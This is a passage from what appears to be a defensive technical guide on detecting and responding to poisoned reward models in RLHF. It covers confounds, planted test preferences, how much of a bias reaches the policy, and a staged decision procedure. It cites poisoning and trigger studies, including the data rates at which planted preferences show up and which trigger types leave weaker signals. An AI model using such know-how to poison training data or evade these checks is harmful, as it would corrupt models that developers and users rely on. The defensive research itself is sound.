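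Four strong public reward models with no connection to this policy showed no bias towards the keyword "AI". On pairs with similar content, they preferred the version containing it only 13% to 30% of the time. But on the policy's own responses, all four gave higher average scores to the ones that mentioned "AI", because those were better written.

The gap was about 2.0 standard deviations of the scores for an 8B Skywork model and 1.3 for QRM, another of the four. With one as the candidate and the other as the reference, the average score difference between the two models would be about 0.8 further from zero for responses containing "AI" than for the rest. This could look like poisoning, although neither model favours the keyword. Comparing scores for versions of equal quality, with and without the keyword, would show that the difference isn't due to poisoning.

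A policy can be unsafe even if the reward model isn't poisoned. When the four public models picked the best of up to 16 responses from this policy, the keyword "AI" became more common. Replacing the reward model wouldn't fix this. The developer has to break the link between content and quality in the policy's responses, for example by retraining the starting policy. In a version of the experiment where responses with and without "AI" were about equally good, picking the best of more responses didn't make the keyword more common.

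A reward model trained on this policy's responses learned to favour the keyword. GPT-4.1, which had no such bias itself, ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the resulting reward model preferred the "AI" version in 76.9% of the matched pairs.

Three methods designed to make reward models more robust didn't remove the preference. The reward model still preferred the "AI" version 62.6% of the time with RRM, 87.0% with InfoRM, and 96.8% with WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. Averaging can remove random differences between training runs, but all of these runs had learned from the same biased data. For the same reason, the clean runs used to measure ordinary variation must be trained without the suspect data.

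### Planting a harmless preference to test the checks

A check that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found something. The developer can measure this by poisoning some test models on purpose, with a preference that does no harm:

1. Choose harmless target content, such as favourable mentions of an obscure vegetable.
2. Add pairs that favour it to the vetted data, at rates such as 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 3%.
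3. Train several reward models at each rate, along with some clean ones.
4. Give them to a checker who doesn't know which models have the preference or what it is.
5. Record how many the checker identifies at each rate, and how many clean models the checker flags.

This gives a detection rate and a false alarm rate for the base-rate formula, but both estimates are very uncertain when the trial is small. If the checker identifies 12 of 20 planted models, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. If it identifies all 20, we can only say with 95% confidence that the rate is above 86%.

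The planted content should be as subtle as a real attack. Chen and colleagues planted a preference that rewarded a distinctive string in the answer when a document contained a certain marker, and found that the kind of content made a large difference. Random capital letters left the strongest signal in the trained policy, followed by emoji, and repeated punctuation left only a weak one. The signal was clear when 1% of the data had the planted preference, weaker at 0.5% and close to zero at 0.1%.

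Those figures are for an audit of finished policies, so the limits for checks on a reward model will be different. A developer who plants only one kind of preference learns little about other kinds, so it makes sense to include at least one promoted topic, one category with reversed labels and one trigger. The test models should have clear labels and restricted access, so that nobody later trains a policy with one by mistake.

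### Estimating the effect on the policy

The size of a preference in the reward model doesn't determine how much of it will reach the policy. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, most of it didn't:

| Task | Bias in the reward model | Shift in the policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents (RepliQA) | 0.48 | 0.08 | 17% |
| Summarising meetings (QMSUM) | 0.53 | 0.12 | 23% |

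The first figure is how much the marker raised the reward model's score for a response containing the planted string. The second is how much the marker raised the policy's log probability of writing the string. An increase of 0.08 multiplies the probability itself by only about 1.08.

A developer shouldn't assume that only a fifth of a bias will get through, for several reasons.

The ratio divides a log-probability by a score, and the two have different units. Doubling all the reward model's scores would halve the ratio even if the policy stayed the same. Part of the 0.48 could also be a constant that the marker adds to every response, which wouldn't affect the best possible policy.

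Second, the policies probably stopped far from the optimum. For the optimal policy, a score advantage of 0.48 raises the log-odds of a response by 0.48/β, where β is the KL coefficient. These experiments used a β of 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO, so the log-odds would rise by 12 or 48. The measured shift was about 0.1. The policies trained for only one pass over the data, and more training or a larger learning rate could transfer much more of the bias to them.

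Third, how much a biased reward model changes behavior depends on the starting policy. In *Alignment Tampering*, PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.001 raised the share of responses mentioning "AI" from 19% to nearly 100% for a policy that already wrote its best responses with the keyword. The researchers then used the same biased preference data to train reward models for two ordinary policies, in which the keyword had no link with quality. For Qwen3-4B, the share roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 21.4%. Llama-3.2-3B started at 11.0% and reached only 15.0%.

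Other attacks had their own thresholds, such as the 82.8% preference rate in Best-of-Venom and the 5% of the data that Rando and Tramèr had to poison to affect the policy. None of these figures is a safe limit for a different set-up.

The best estimate comes from running the developer's own training code. The developer can run a short, isolated round of reinforcement learning with the candidate and another with a clean reference model, then compare how often the two policies produce the suspicious content. Both rounds need to be repeated with several seeds, because a single run could easily miss a planted preference. Chen and colleagues found that the planted preference left a strong signal in some of their policies, while others were indistinguishable from clean ones.

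A small increase can still matter in a widely used product. If a policy answers a million questions a day and the share of answers promoting a company rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, users will see a thousand more of these answers each day.

### From a flag to a decision

Before running the checks, the developer should decide which differences will count as flags. If any appear, the developer should postpone reinforcement learning and investigate them in four steps.

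To see whether the flagged difference can be reproduced, the checker confirms the file hashes, chat template and numerical precision, then scores the same text again. Next, the checker looks for the difference in the same slice of the untouched scored set. If it is still there, the developer retrains the candidate on the same data with two or three new seeds. A difference that appears in all of the retrained models probably comes from the data, the base model or the settings. If it appears only in the original, it may result from that model's seed, but someone could also have altered the model's files or interfered with its training.

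**2. Tracing it to a data source.** The quickest way is to search each source for the flagged content and count the pairs where it appears only in the chosen response and those where it appears only in the rejected one. In *Alignment Tampering*, only the chosen response mentioned "AI" in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. When the keyword was not linked to quality, the figures were 5.7% and 9.2%. A large imbalance in one source shows where to look, but it doesn't show whether the cause is poisoning or a real difference in quality.

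If the search finds nothing, the developer can retrain on half of the sources at a time. With 16 sources, one of which is poisoned, four rounds are enough to find it, provided that the poisoned source keeps more than half of its usual effect when the mix of data changes. Finding several poisoned sources would take longer.

**3. Retraining without the source.** The developer trains some new reward models without the suspected source and, for comparison, others without an unsuspected source of similar size. If the difference disappears only in the first group, the suspected source caused it. The developer can then use the innocent explanations above to help judge whether that source was poisoned.

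**4. Comparing again.** The checker runs all the checks on the new candidate, because removing a source can cause other problems. The flagged slice needs only one test this time, at the 5% level, because the checker chose it in advance. The log should include every retrained model, because a developer who keeps retraining until one passes may end up with a poisoned model that passed by luck.

The results then lead to one of three decisions:

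| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The difference doesn't appear on the untouched scored set | Proceed |
| It appears only in the original model | Proceed with a retrained model that passes every check, and find out whether anyone altered the original |
| It has an innocent cause | Proceed if the preference is acceptable, and otherwise correct the data and retrain |
| It disappears when the developer removes one source | Proceed with the new model, and check everything else trained on that source |
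| It remains, the cause is unknown, and the possible harm is limited | Restrict |
| It remains and affects safety, or a trigger reverses the model's preferences | Stop |

Restricting means training under tighter conditions. The developer can leave out prompts on the affected topic, strengthen the KL penalty, stop training early, and test the policy for the suspicious content before anyone uses it.

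The developer can also combine the candidate with clean reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues tried using the median score of several models, which a single poisoned model would have difficulty changing. The models' prompt constants have to match first, so they trained each model to give the two responses in a pair scores that add up to roughly zero. Banerjee and colleagues strengthen the KL penalty for responses on which the reward models disagree. If only the candidate favours the target content, the models should disagree strongly on responses that contain it. Both methods were designed for ordinary errors, so a developer should test them on a planted preference first.

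How much evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If there is an 11% chance that the reward model is poisoned, a delay is worthwhile whenever training with a poisoned model would do more than about nine times as much damage as the delay. A week's delay is easily justified for a chatbot that could learn to help with violent crimes, but may not be for an internal prototype that could learn a slight preference for one brand of soft drink.

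Whoever decides should have the authority to stop the run and shouldn't be responsible for the launch date or for buying the data. In a large company, this could be the head of security or safety, advised by the checker and someone who knows the data. A small team can ask a colleague from another project. During the investigation, the team should limit who knows about the flag, because the attacker may be an annotator, a vendor or an employee.

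The record should let someone else repeat the work:

- hashes of the candidate, the reference models and both scored sets
- the version of every data source, with the people or models that labelled it
- the seeds and settings of every reward model, including those that nobody used
- every slice tested, with its p-value before and after correction
- each innocent explanation, how the checker tested it and the result
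- the decision, the reasons for it, who made it and who disagreed

The team should keep the record and the flagged model for as long as any policy trained from the same data is in use. If users later report strange behaviour, investigators can run the reported responses through the flagged model and see whether it gives them high scores.
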